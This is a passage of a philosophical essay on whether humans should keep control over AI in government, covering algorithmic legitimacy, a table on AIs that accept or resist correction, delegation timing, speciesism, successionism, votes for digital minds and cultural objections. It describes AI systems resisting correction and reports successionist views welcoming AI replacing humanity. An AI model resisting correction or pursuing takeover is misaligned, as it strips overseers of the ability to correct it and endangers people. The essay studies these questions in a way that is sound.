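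His example is a warehouse where Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, but Danaher thinks it isn't enough for a system that decides whom to investigate for tax evasion, because people subject to coercion must be able to examine the factors behind it as well as its general purpose.

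He accepts that such systems can bring large benefits, including better tax collection and perhaps less bias, so he doesn't recommend resisting them outright. He also doubts the remedies. If experts review the algorithm, power passes to the experts. If everyone gets an AI assistant to explain the government's AI, people may simply defer to the assistant. He notes that top-ranked players could be a disadvantage in chess teams of people and computers because they second-guessed the computer too often.

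*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) disputes his explanation. It argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations, and that these rights and obligations don't seem to bind algorithms in the same way. An official who hides her reasons for refusing a building permit wrongs the applicant, but it's unclear whether a program can owe anyone an explanation. The paper concludes that philosophers need a new account of why rule by algorithm would be illegitimate, and doesn't claim that such rule would be legitimate.

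This criticism is stronger against a full handover than against delegation. A minister who uses an opaque program to refuse permits still owes applicants her reasons, but after a full handover there might be no minister with that duty.

A vote for AI rule lets people participate once, but it doesn't help them understand the decisions that follow. Some voters may accept that in return for better results. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives them some support, because he argued that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can judge this from the authority's record without understanding its reasoning, but only if they can check the record themselves. A good record on unemployment, for example, would prove very little if the AI government also compiled the figures.

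### Trust where nobody can check

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a "legitimacy paradox", in which a decision by an AI system with a known objective can look more legitimate than the same decision by an official using personal judgement. Sahoo claims that this impression is strongest in the most complex areas, so people trust AI most where trust is most dangerous because they are least able to check the system.

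This is a conjecture from one paragraph of an appendix to a workshop paper, and Sahoo gives no data on trust to support it. The nearest evidence comes from small studies unrelated to government. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing research said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. That included 43.5% of non-researchers and 30% of researchers, but the sample was too small to show a real difference between the groups. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed 22 people as they checked articles based on data. Those with less data literacy were more willing to leave the checking to AI, which fits the paradox, but participants also trusted the AI more when they could see its reasoning, which does not.

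*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), by contrast, argues that decisions without comprehensible reasons look arbitrary even when they are correct, so the public sees opaque government as less legitimate. Both effects could be real. People may not care how the system works when it grants their permit in ten minutes, but they will want to know if it rejects their application.

If the paradox is real, a vote makes it worse. The objections from Estlund, Pettit and Kolodny concern an AI's right to rule, which voters can at least help give it, while the paradox is about how much their vote shows about the AI. If people trusted the AI mainly because they couldn't see its mistakes, an 80% majority for AI rule would be weak evidence that it deserved power.

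The next vote would matter even more than the first, and people might be less able to act on it. In Sahoo's model, an institution that delegates everything to AI loses 8% of its capacity to contest AI decisions each year, and another 9% a year if it doesn't use that capacity. At those rates, 39% of the capacity would remain after a five-year term of AI rule, and 16% after ten years. Sahoo took the rates from research on outsourcing and fading skills, so they are very rough. But a voter who wants an AI government for a trial period should also want to pay some people to practise governing during it.

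### Whether anyone could tell that an AI was good

The objections about legitimacy apply even to a perfect AI. The other difficulty is that nobody can yet confirm that an AI has good values. Anthropic relies on this point in *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026 to describe how it wants Claude to behave, and which it uses in training. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct or stop it, and for now to give this priority over its broader ethical judgement.

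The reasoning covers four cases:

| | The AI accepts correction | The AI resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Good values** | People lose a little, when they stop something that was worth doing | People may well avoid catastrophe, but only by luck |
| **Bad values** | People can avert the disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

People might choose differently if they knew which row they were in. Since they don't, they have to compare a small loss in the top row with a potentially enormous one in the bottom row. Suppose that accepting correction loses 1 unit of value when the AI's values are good and prevents a loss of 1,000 when they are bad. Accepting correction is then worthwhile whenever the chance of bad values is above about 0.1%. Nobody could honestly claim to be about 99.9% sure that a current system's values are good.

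Claude can accept correction without obeying every order. It may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Anthropic also wants Claude to value this kind of safety for its own sake, and not only because of the argument for it, which an AI with bad values might well find unconvincing.

The table leaves out the people who do the correcting. If they are malicious, an AI with good values that accepts correction could be worse than one that resists. Anthropic acknowledges that a fully obedient AI would be only as good as the people in charge of it. It says Claude owes cooperation only to legitimate overseers, which excludes a thief who has stolen the model and employees who bypass the company's official procedures. This restriction helps less if the company's official decisions are bad.

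Anthropic presents the arrangement as temporary. It expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows, and accepts that it may be imposing restrictions it would regret if it could verify Claude's values. The argument therefore supports the human-control premise only if that premise is read as a safeguard.

Bentham's Bulldog also wants proof of alignment first, unless the alternative is worse. He approvingly cites another passage of the same constitution, in which Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow the true ethics if there is one. However, his conditions of alignment and philosophical aptitude work against each other, because an AI that is good at philosophy will sometimes reach moral conclusions that people reject. If an AI recommended killing every predator in the national parks to spare their prey, people could not tell from the recommendation alone whether it had discovered a moral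 truth or its training had given it a strange obsession.

He suggests asking the AI whether it has found an objective truth, once people have some assurance that it's good at philosophy. But people would have to get that assurance partly by judging the AI's conclusions, including those they can't assess. His better idea is to require the leading companies' models to agree before any of them receives power. If each of three models has a 10% chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.1%. But companies train their models on much the same text with similar methods. If one shared cause produced all the flaws, the chance that all three are flawed would be 10%, and their agreement would reassure people without being evidence that the models were sound.

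He also says that if handover happens early, it should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. He discussed this in an interview with Forethought, along with the possibility of elected AI representatives such as a "President Claude". If people could really use such a process, they would be delegating power to AI, which is compatible with the human-control premise. They would also have a veto over AI, though they would rarely use it.

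### Ten years of waiting

Some invented numbers show when it makes sense to wait for better evidence. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, suppose that permanent human rule is worth 0.6. AI rule is worth 0.9 if the AI is aligned and 0 if it isn't. The chance that it's aligned is 0.7 now and would be 0.95 after ten years of study, which would cost 0.02. The two options are then worth:

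$$\text{hand over now} = 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$$

$$\text{wait ten years} = 0.95 \times 0.9 - 0.02 = 0.835$$

Handing over now is slightly better than never doing it, but waiting is much better than either.

Waiting looks worse if human rule could end in ruin, for example through a nuclear war that an AI government would have prevented. If ruin is worth 0 and has a probability $r$ each year, people have to survive ten years to benefit from the study, so waiting is worth

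$$0.855\,(1-r)^{10} - 0.02$$

This falls below 0.63 once $r$ passes about 2.7% a year, which amounts to a 24% chance of ruin over the decade.

| Assumptions | Hand over now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.63 | 0.835 |
| Study raises the chance of alignment only to 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.628 |
| A misaligned AI is worth −1 | 0.33 | 0.785 |
| Human rule has a 2% yearly risk of ruin | 0.63 | 0.679 |
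| Human rule has a 3% yearly risk of ruin | 0.63 | 0.610 |

The value of human rule, 0.6, has no effect on the choice between handing over now and waiting, because both options end in AI rule. It matters only if never handing over is also an option. The study also doesn't have to raise the chance of alignment to 0.95 to be worthwhile, since just over 0.72 is enough.

It matters much more that the study improves the AI. People can't expect the chance to rise just because they look more closely. If you think there is a 70% chance that a coin under a cup shows heads, then lifting the cup has a 70% chance of making you certain of heads and a 30% chance of making you certain of tails. Your estimate will still average 70%. To raise the chance reliably from 70% to 95%, researchers would have to spend the ten years fixing the AI.

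Suppose instead that the study only tests whether the AI is aligned. The AI passes about 74% of the time, and an AI that passes has a 95% chance of being aligned. The rest of the time, the test correctly rejects the AI, and people go on governing themselves. Waiting is then worth about 0.77, which is still better than handing over now. But handing over now becomes the better choice if the yearly risk of ruin over those ten years exceeds about 1.9%.

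In this version the value of human rule matters a great deal, because people fall back on it when the AI fails. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that an unguided future is worth less than a hundredth of the best one. If human rule is worth 0.01 instead of 0.6, the test is worth about 0.61 and people should skip it, because a test that can only give power back to people gains them almost nothing. Someone with this view would still wait for researchers to improve the AI.

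The result also depends on whether 2.7% is a realistic risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years at one in six, or about 0.2% a year on average, and attributed most of that risk to AI. The next ten years could be much more dangerous than average, especially if companies race to build superintelligence while everyone else waits. But handing control early to an AI that might be misaligned is a poor remedy if governments could instead agree to slow the race.

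Finally, waiting is better only if the resulting loss is less than about 0.22. Ten years is a very short delay on a scale that includes all future generations, but it could be far too long for a seventy-year-old with a disease that AI might cure. She doesn't need an AI government for that, because an AI system can design the drug while people go on deciding whether to approve it. The loss from waiting therefore includes only the benefits that people can't get by delegating work to AI.

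## The charge that favouring humans is arbitrary

That calculation counts only what waiting costs people. If AI systems have interests of their own, keeping them out of power might also wrong them. Some critics think people have no better reason for doing so than that the systems aren't human. They call this speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. The charge runs roughly like this:

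1. Species membership doesn't matter morally in itself.
2. Some AI systems may have, now or later, every capacity that gives a person a claim to share power.
3. Beings with the same relevant capacities have the same claim.
4. So a rule that reserves power for humans may wrong those systems for no good reason.

Excluding a system from government wrongs it only if it has the relevant capacities, so the charge has no force until such systems exist. But a permanent rule adopted now would also cover any such systems that came later.

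### From pigs to successors

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). *Science and Speciesism* explains that critics of speciesism think comparable interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species, so a pig's pain counts as much as equal pain in a child.

This principle requires people to consider a being's interests, but it doesn't require them to give that being political power. Singer wrote that it's meaningless to talk of a dog's right to vote because dogs can't vote. An AI system could fill in a ballot paper and explain its choice, so people can't dismiss its claim for the same reason. But a society can take a being's interests seriously without giving it a vote, as it does with five-year-olds. Anyone making the charge must therefore also argue that those who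 must live under a government and can judge its policies should have a say in choosing it. Most supporters of democracy already believe this about adult citizens.

Successionism goes much further. It holds that AI may or should replace humanity as the holder of power or the main bearer of value. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version in *Mind Children* (1988). He imagined robots as humanity's children, who would work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes as we, their elderly parents, faded away.

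Sutton makes the same comparison. He asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, according to an October 2025 essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. When the writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI companies to aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond people that people would want it to replace them. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the most precious thing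 in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame, which AI might carry much further. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said AI should just be a tool, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

Over drinks afterwards, a biologist looked forward to merging people with AI and accepted that only a select group would make it through. A researcher at a major AI company thought it was fine if nobody did, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Vox's reporter had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't tell how senior these two are. People who attend a symposium on worthy successors are also a poor sample of the industry. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people want AI to take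 over from us but that those who do are in very influential positions. Google's co-founder Larry Page may be one of them. According to Vox, he accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 for opposing a takeover by digital minds.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea appeals to people because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and it's a relief to see humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable. That is plausible, but a comforting belief can still be true, and the belief that one's own species matters most is comforting too.

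A bigger problem with Faggella's torch argument is that even if an AI could have far more valuable experiences than people, it wouldn't follow that the AI should rule them, let alone that they should die out. A society could run such an AI and still elect its own government.

### Which side are you on?

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the first step of the charge. In "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, he agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but argued that nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view. Humans matter more to us, and he thought "it's a human being" could be a good reason to help someone. A critic who judges by rationality or the capacity to suffer instead is relying on features that also matter because they matter to us.

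He then imagined aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than people at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence makes a society unstable, so they offer to manage us and painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. In a harsher version, they conclude that the universe would be better off without us. Williams thought the only question left then was "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

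*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams and reports how his critics answered him. Singer said he would be on the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever decide to remove humanity, but if that were the only way to avoid much greater misery, he thought people should accept the decision. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu said people could resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams, who wanted to know whether they could justify resisting morally. Speaking of Research, a group that defends experiments on animals, expected truly moral aliens to leave us alone. Powerful countries have harmed weaker ones while claiming to help them, which gives us reason to doubt this.

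Williams compared resisting the aliens to defending a culture against a group that wants to absorb it. This comparison gives people a way to refuse the offer of a benevolent AI government that Forethought published. They can say that the society is theirs, without having to prove that they would govern better.

But a racist can also appeal to loyalty. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes, raises the questions of which loyalties are acceptable and why loyalty to humans wouldn't need a justification. Williams had noticed that racists usually invent facts about intelligence or character to justify their prejudice, while people who favour humans mostly give no further reason. Savulescu answered that a racist could stop giving reasons too. That seems right, and stopping wouldn't make the racism any better.

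Savulescu also called species membership arbitrary because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagined discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon, and expected that nobody would care very much. Grau accepts this but thinks it misses Williams's point, because people care about the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics. Their silicon neighbours would still be human in that sense.

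This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it makes Williams's argument less useful to anyone who wants a permanent line between people and machines. If silicon neighbours can be human in the everyday sense, a digital mind that had grown up in a family, held a job and cried at funerals might eventually be human in that sense too, and loyalty would then be a reason to include it.

An AI system that cared about its own kind could also use Williams's argument from loyalty to resist us. He gives people a reason to defend their own self-government, but the other side doesn't have to accept that reason, and it doesn't entitle people to govern anyone else.

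### What Kagan makes of Superman

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, doubts that most people are speciesists. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics reports his example of Superman, who comes from another planet. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because he isn't human. Kagan concludes that people care about persons, which roughly means self-aware beings who can reason and plan.

Some humans, such as a baby with severe brain damage, will never be persons in this sense, but most people still give the baby a higher status than a pig with similar abilities. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) therefore suggests modal personism, the view that it also matters whether someone could have been a person. The baby could have been one without the injury, while the pig could not.

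Kagan isn't confident that anyone can defend this view adequately. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* doubts that anyone can explain why it should matter beyond saying it feels right. Singer's reply, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), objects that natural law ethicists have long held a similar view, which already has many critics. *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism* is friendlier to the view but rejects Kagan's argument that most people aren't speciesists.

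If Kagan is right, most people are not speciesists, but the case for keeping AI out of power is weaker, because an AI that was a person would have the same moral status as Superman. The modal part of his view might also give moral status to too many things. If a damaged brain counts because it could have been a person's, perhaps a computer that filters spam counts because it could have run a digital mind. Kagan could answer that the computer could have run a person but could not have been one, though he would then have to explain why the same isn't true of the brain.

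### Looking after one's own

Partiality is easier to defend if the argument starts with family. Most people think a father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons even though the money would do more good for a stranger's child. Perhaps humans may similarly favour one another because they share a history and a form of life.

But if the father is also a judge, he may not favour his daughter in court. The more public power someone exercises over others, the less they may favour some over the rest. A government taxes and punishes everyone under it, so while partiality towards humans might justify funding hospitals before data centres, it can't justify ruling digital minds without giving them any say.

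Moravec and Sutton compare AI to humanity's children to support the opposite conclusion. They are right that it would be monstrous for parents to keep an off switch for a grown-up child. But parents know roughly what a child will become because billions of children have grown up before, and nobody has that experience with superintelligence. A grown-up child also gets one vote and a home of their own, not control of the parents' house. So the comparison supports giving AI some independence at most, and only once people know what the AI they have made is like.

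### Whether evolution earns humans a preference

Some opponents of succession defend humans on grounds that an impartial observer could accept. They argue that evolution tested human motives over a very long time, whereas AI is new and may lack something that a civilisation needs to survive. They appeal to the Lindy effect, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. In a simple version, something that has lasted $T$ years has this chance of lasting another $t$:

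$$P = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

If we estimate a civilisation's chance of survival only from how long it has already lasted, humans, who have existed for about 300,000 years, would have about a 99.7% chance of lasting another thousand. An AI civilisation that had lasted ten years would have about a 1% chance. On these estimates, even someone who cares only about intelligence flourishing somewhere would want to keep humans.

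One version of the argument uses a thought experiment in which every ant is replaced with one as clever as a pigeon but without the instincts to dig nests or feed the young. The clever ants would die out because they aren't clever enough to work out how to do what ordinary ants do by instinct. A superintelligence might likewise lack some unglamorous trait that nobody knows it needs.

A superintelligence could read a great deal about ants and about why civilisations fail, so the comparison probably underestimates it. The formula also makes sense only if you know nothing except how long something has lasted, but we know that humans lived without nuclear weapons for nearly all of those 300,000 years. If a long record earned a species the right to rule, horseshoe crabs, which have existed for more than 400 million years, would have a much better claim than we do.

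The argument is still a good reason not to let humanity die out while AI is unproven. It's also a reason for people to keep enough control to correct an AI that turns out to lack something important. But the argument would weaken as AI built up a record of its own, so it belongs with the view that human control is a safeguard.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with species

Plenty of people who like Superman wouldn't want him as president for life, because nobody could remove him if he changed. They could object to a human with the same powers for the same reason. The case for human control often rests on similar grounds. Nobody can yet verify an AI system's values, its developer can change every copy at once, and voters might be unable to remove it.

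We can test whether these reasons depend on species by applying them to a human. Suppose a woman could make a million copies of herself overnight, and her employer could rewrite the copies' opinions. Most people would refuse to let the copies vote in the next day's election, even though every copy was as human as the original. They would be objecting to the copying and the rewriting, so it isn't speciesist to object to the same things in AI.

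This seems the best reply to the charge for now. But safety can be a pretext. Opponents of votes for women often claimed that women lacked the judgement for politics, and evidence of women's judgement rarely changed their minds. Someone who wants to exclude AI for safety reasons should be able to name the evidence that would make them reconsider. If no evidence would, safety probably isn't their real reason.

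The philosopher Sven Nyholm raises a more basic difficulty. According to Chin and colleagues' summary of his 2022 work, he thinks self-control is usually good but control over others is not, with slavery as the extreme case. So people can't assume that controlling AI is good merely because losing control sounds bad. Vacek (2023) replied that limited but considerable control over AI is still desirable.

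People who set their own taxes and run their own schools are controlling themselves. But if some AI systems are digital minds, meaning they have experiences or interests that matter morally, then people who delete or retrain them are controlling others. A parliament can go from self-government to governing others without changing any laws. Suppose a country has ten million people, all represented in parliament, and later gains forty million digital minds that must obey its laws. If only humans can vote, a fifth of the population governs the rest. Among humans, we would call that minority rule, as in South Africa under apartheid.

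People sometimes have good reasons to control others. A doctor can quarantine a patient, and parents can stop a toddler from running into the road. But they must be able to justify the control to somebody who takes the patient's or child's interests seriously, and most of us expect the control to end when the reason for it does.

### How likely digital minds are

In early 2025, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 experts on digital minds, AI, forecasting and related subjects about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 65% chance that someone will create them this century, and a 20% chance that they will exist by 2030. People who study digital minds may be readier than most to believe in them, but a larger 2025 survey of 582 AI researchers by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues found similar expectations.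 The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance that it would by 2100.

These are forecasts, and there is no test for consciousness to check them against. In January 2026, Derek Shiller and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to weigh the evidence about particular systems according to many competing theories. They found that the evidence counted against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it did for simpler AI. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, though it's unclear whether the improvements have anything to do with consciousness. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see Claude, describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain.

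Asking the systems doesn't help much, because they learned to talk about feelings from people who have them, and a developer can train a model to claim or deny experiences. *Should The Future Be Human?* notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI has nothing resembling them. But nobody knows whether brain waves are essential to consciousness or just the way brains happen to produce it.

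Consciousness alone wouldn't give an AI a claim to share power. A system that could suffer but didn't understand politics would need protection more than a vote, and another system might understand the national budget perfectly without experiencing anything. The second step of the charge is most convincing for a system that both has experiences and understands politics, so it's less likely to be true than these forecasts of experience suggest.

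### One billion copies

Suppose such systems do exist and people decide to treat them as equals. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that beings that can copy themselves would cause serious trouble for one person, one vote. If there are one billion digital minds and their number doubles every year, there will be eight billion after three years, about as many as there are people. After ten years there will be about a trillion, and people will have less than 1% of the votes.

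In general, if there are $N$ digital minds now and $H$ people, and the number of digital minds doubles every $d$ years, they match the number of people after

$$t = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

| Digital minds at the start | Doubling time | Time to match 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 year | 3 years |
| 1 million | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 23 years |
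| 1 million | 1 month | 13 months |

Starting with a thousandth as many digital minds would delay their majority by only ten years, so a society would gain little by cautiously extending the vote to a few of them unless it also limited their growth. A shortage of chips and electricity would eventually slow the doubling, but perhaps not before they had a majority.

Copying would also let people buy elections. A party that expected to lose by 200,000 votes could pay to create 200,001 digital minds that agreed with it. Human parents have to wait eighteen years for each extra vote, and the child may well vote differently from them.

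Uncertainty about consciousness makes this worse. If a billion systems all run the same model, probably either all of them are digital minds or none are. Giving each a fifth of a vote because there's a 20% chance that they are minds would then be wrong in both cases, and it would still add up to 200 million votes.

One condition for accepting AI as a successor in *Should The Future Be Human?* is that there are clearly many distinct individuals. The paper leaves open whether many instances of one model would be more like a nation or a hive mind. A billion instances might deserve a billion votes if they are like a nation, but arguably only one if they are like a hive mind.

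### Four ways to respond

The simplest response is to let only humans vote, as every country does now. Digital minds could still be protected from cruelty, much as foreign residents who can't vote in national elections can still go to court. Denying digital minds the vote is reasonable while nobody knows whether they have experiences. It would be much harder to defend permanently, because most foreign residents can vote in another country or eventually become citizens, and a digital mind could do neither.

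**Capped representation.** A parliament could give digital minds a fixed share of its seats, however many of them there were. The European Parliament already does something similar by giving small countries more seats per person. Malta has one member for roughly every 90,000 people and Germany one for roughly every 870,000, but hardly anyone thinks this treats Germans as inferior. The larger countries accepted it so that they wouldn't swamp the smaller ones.

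However, a cap protects human control less than it seems to. Suppose digital minds have 10 seats out of 100, and two human parties have 46 and 44. If the digital members vote together, they decide the outcome whenever the two parties oppose each other. People would keep the final say only if human voters could change the cap. For the cap to represent digital minds fairly, their developers must also be unable to choose how they vote.

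**Limited rights.** *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposed giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Its main argument is human safety, so the proposal doesn't depend on AI being conscious. If people can shut an AI system down at will and it can't legally own anything, it has little to lose by attacking them, and people who expect an attack have a reason to strike first. The proposed rights would let people and AI systems trade, and if both sides profit, both have a reason to keep the peace.

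This could work well while AI systems need something from people. An AI that could do everything more cheaply itself would lose much less by ending the trade. People could lose control even if trade stayed peaceful, because AI systems with property could become rich and spend their money on lobbying. American states that deny AI legal personhood have already ruled out most of the proposal, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also opposes personhood.

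One option is not to build AIs that could suffer or count as persons. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial suffering. In 2025, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman argued that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person. If nobody creates such a mind, nobody is wronged by its lack of a vote. Faggella might answer that the universe would lose enormous amounts of bliss, but most people don't think couples wrong anybody by deciding not to have children.

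Nobody knows which designs would produce a digital mind, so a company could build one by accident, or build one on purpose and deny it. But developers can at least avoid trying to build one. Of the four responses, only this one avoids the conflict between human control and fairness to digital minds, so it seems the best place to start. A government that relied on it completely would have no plan if the policy failed, so it would be sensible to protect possible digital minds from cruelty now and to work out how a cap might operate before anyone needs one. Granting property rights seems riskier, because they would be hard to withdraw from an AI system that had become rich.

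### What happens to the four readings

The charge most weakens the case for human control as an end in itself. People are entitled to value running their own affairs, and the loyalty to humanity that Williams defends gives them a reason to turn down a benevolent ruler. But a digital mind might value running its own affairs just as much. So the charge defeats the claim that humans should govern everyone, including digital minds, simply because they are human, but not the more modest claim that humans should govern themselves.

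If control is a right of the governed, the charge changes who holds that right. At present only humans can exercise it, so it supports human control. Once digital minds that can understand politics have to live under a government, the same right would support giving them a share in governing. Excluding them permanently would require a different argument.

The charge barely applies to human control as a safeguard, because that reading isn't based on species. People who hold it would also deny power to the woman with a million rewritable copies.

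The premise can also still serve as a starting point that people share for different reasons. The bishop and the safety engineer can vote for the same clause on AI in government. Only the bishop would want the clause to be permanent, so they could add a date on which parliament has to review it.

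## The charge that the premise is parochial

The charge is that the human-control premise expresses the outlook of one culture or generation and treats it as everybody's. A review date would satisfy the engineer but would not answer this charge. It also differs from the charge of speciesism, because a critic can agree that humans may favour humans and still ask which humans came up with the idea of being in charge.

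### Masters and possessors

In 1637, René Descartes hoped that science would make people the masters and possessors of nature. Critics say the premise still relies on his picture of a sovereign humanity and its obedient tools.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles attacked a similar picture in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She argued that the idea of a self who acts on the world through free individual choice fitted, at best, the few people with enough wealth, power and leisure to see themselves that way. Posthumanists like Hayles see people as parts of larger systems that also include machines and other organisms. She applied this view to AI in *Bacteria to AI* (2025). If a decision emerges from such a system, it may be hard to find anyone who has the final say.

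But people can direct a process that none of them carries out alone. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on an American navy ship for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). The crew and their instruments worked out the ship's position together, but the captain could still turn the ship round.

The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom starts from the Buddhist teaching that nobody has a fixed, independent self. In *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), he judges AI largely by whether it reduces suffering, and wants it to become ethically as well as technically excellent. He doesn't make human sovereignty the goal. Someone who reasons this way could accept an AI government that clearly reduced suffering more than a human one would. Hongladarom's view is therefore compatible with human control as a safeguard, but not as an end in itself.

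Confucian writers disagree with one another. Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation, wrote in *Noema* in 2020 that Chinese traditions don't place people above the rest of nature, and that this may explain why Chinese thinkers have panicked less about AI. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong is more worried. In "Rituals and Machines" (2019) he argued that people become good by practising with one another, so they may lose moral skill if machines take over the practice. This reason for people to keep doing things themselves hardly appears in Western safety policy.

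Confucian political thought is also more accepting of unelected rulers if they are virtuous, which might seem to favour a virtuous AI, but an AI that nobody could remove would fail Mencius's test for a king. He held that a king who ruined his people had stopped being a king, and that Heaven sees as the people see.

Ubuntu is an African tradition in which people become persons through their relationships with others. The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi applied it to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). He objected that automated systems concentrate resources in a few hands and that their makers exclude the communities who have to live with them. He wants more people to control AI, rather than for humans to hand control over to it.

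"Making Kin with the Machines" (2018), in which Jason Edward Lewis and three co-authors draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, comes closest to rejecting the premise. They deny that humans are the height or centre of creation, and ask whether people should treat AI as kin, with duties on both sides, instead of as a slave. Such duties would limit what people may do with AI, but wouldn't necessarily require them to let it govern.

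Most of these writers therefore reject mastery and leave room for people to correct their institutions. None of them speaks for a whole tradition, and many Buddhists and Confucians would disagree with them. Even if the premise had come entirely from the West, it could still be right.

AI rule would probably be no less parochial. Mohammad Atari and colleagues reported in *Which Humans?* (2023) that GPT models' answers to questions about values were similar to those of people in Western countries, and that the similarity decreased with a country's cultural distance from the United States. Those models are old, and training can change such answers. But somebody has to choose the training, and most of the companies that do so for the leading models are in California.

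### How Beijing words it

Chinese official texts assert human control at least as plainly as Western ones. In 2021, an expert committee under China's science ministry published ethical norms for AI that give people the right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and stop a system, so that AI is always under human control. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, also calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. In September 2025, version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework added preventing loss of control to its principles.

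The EU's AI Act is narrower because it requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, but European texts are more specific about which humans should benefit. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to protect individual autonomy and the integrity of democratic processes. The Chinese initiative calls for a "people-centred" approach and respect for national sovereignty. A government can be people-centred by benefiting its people, even if it never lets them choose their leaders. China's 2023 rules for generative AI also require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the subversion of state power, so the ruling party's control over AI is built into the rules.

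This makes it hard to call the premise Western if it says only that humans should control AI, but the Chinese government doesn't accept the stronger version, that the public should be able to correct and replace whoever governs. Similar wording is also weak evidence that two cultures reached the same idea separately, because Chinese drafters could have read the Asilomar principles.

### Fifty-one per cent for an AI in parliament

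Official texts don't show what ordinary people want, and surveys only partly do. IE University in Spain has asked Europeans about technology every year since 2019. *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that in the 2019 survey, a quarter of people in eight countries would have preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country.

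In the 2021 edition, which made headlines, researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about having fewer members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. NBC Washington reports that 51% of Europeans and 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea, while 60% of Americans opposed it. This looks like good evidence that opposition to AI rule is a Western attitude.

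However, Europeans disagreed just as much among themselves. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) puts opposition at 69% in Britain, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany, while 66% in Spain were in favour. Support was therefore at least 35 points higher in Spain than in Britain, about the same as the gap between China and the United States. Each country had only about 250 respondents, so its figure could easily be off by six points, but that wouldn't close gaps of this size.

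The question also means something different in China. The National People's Congress has nearly 3,000 members and has never voted down a bill that the leadership put before it, so someone in Shanghai who would give some of its seats to an AI isn't giving up much control.

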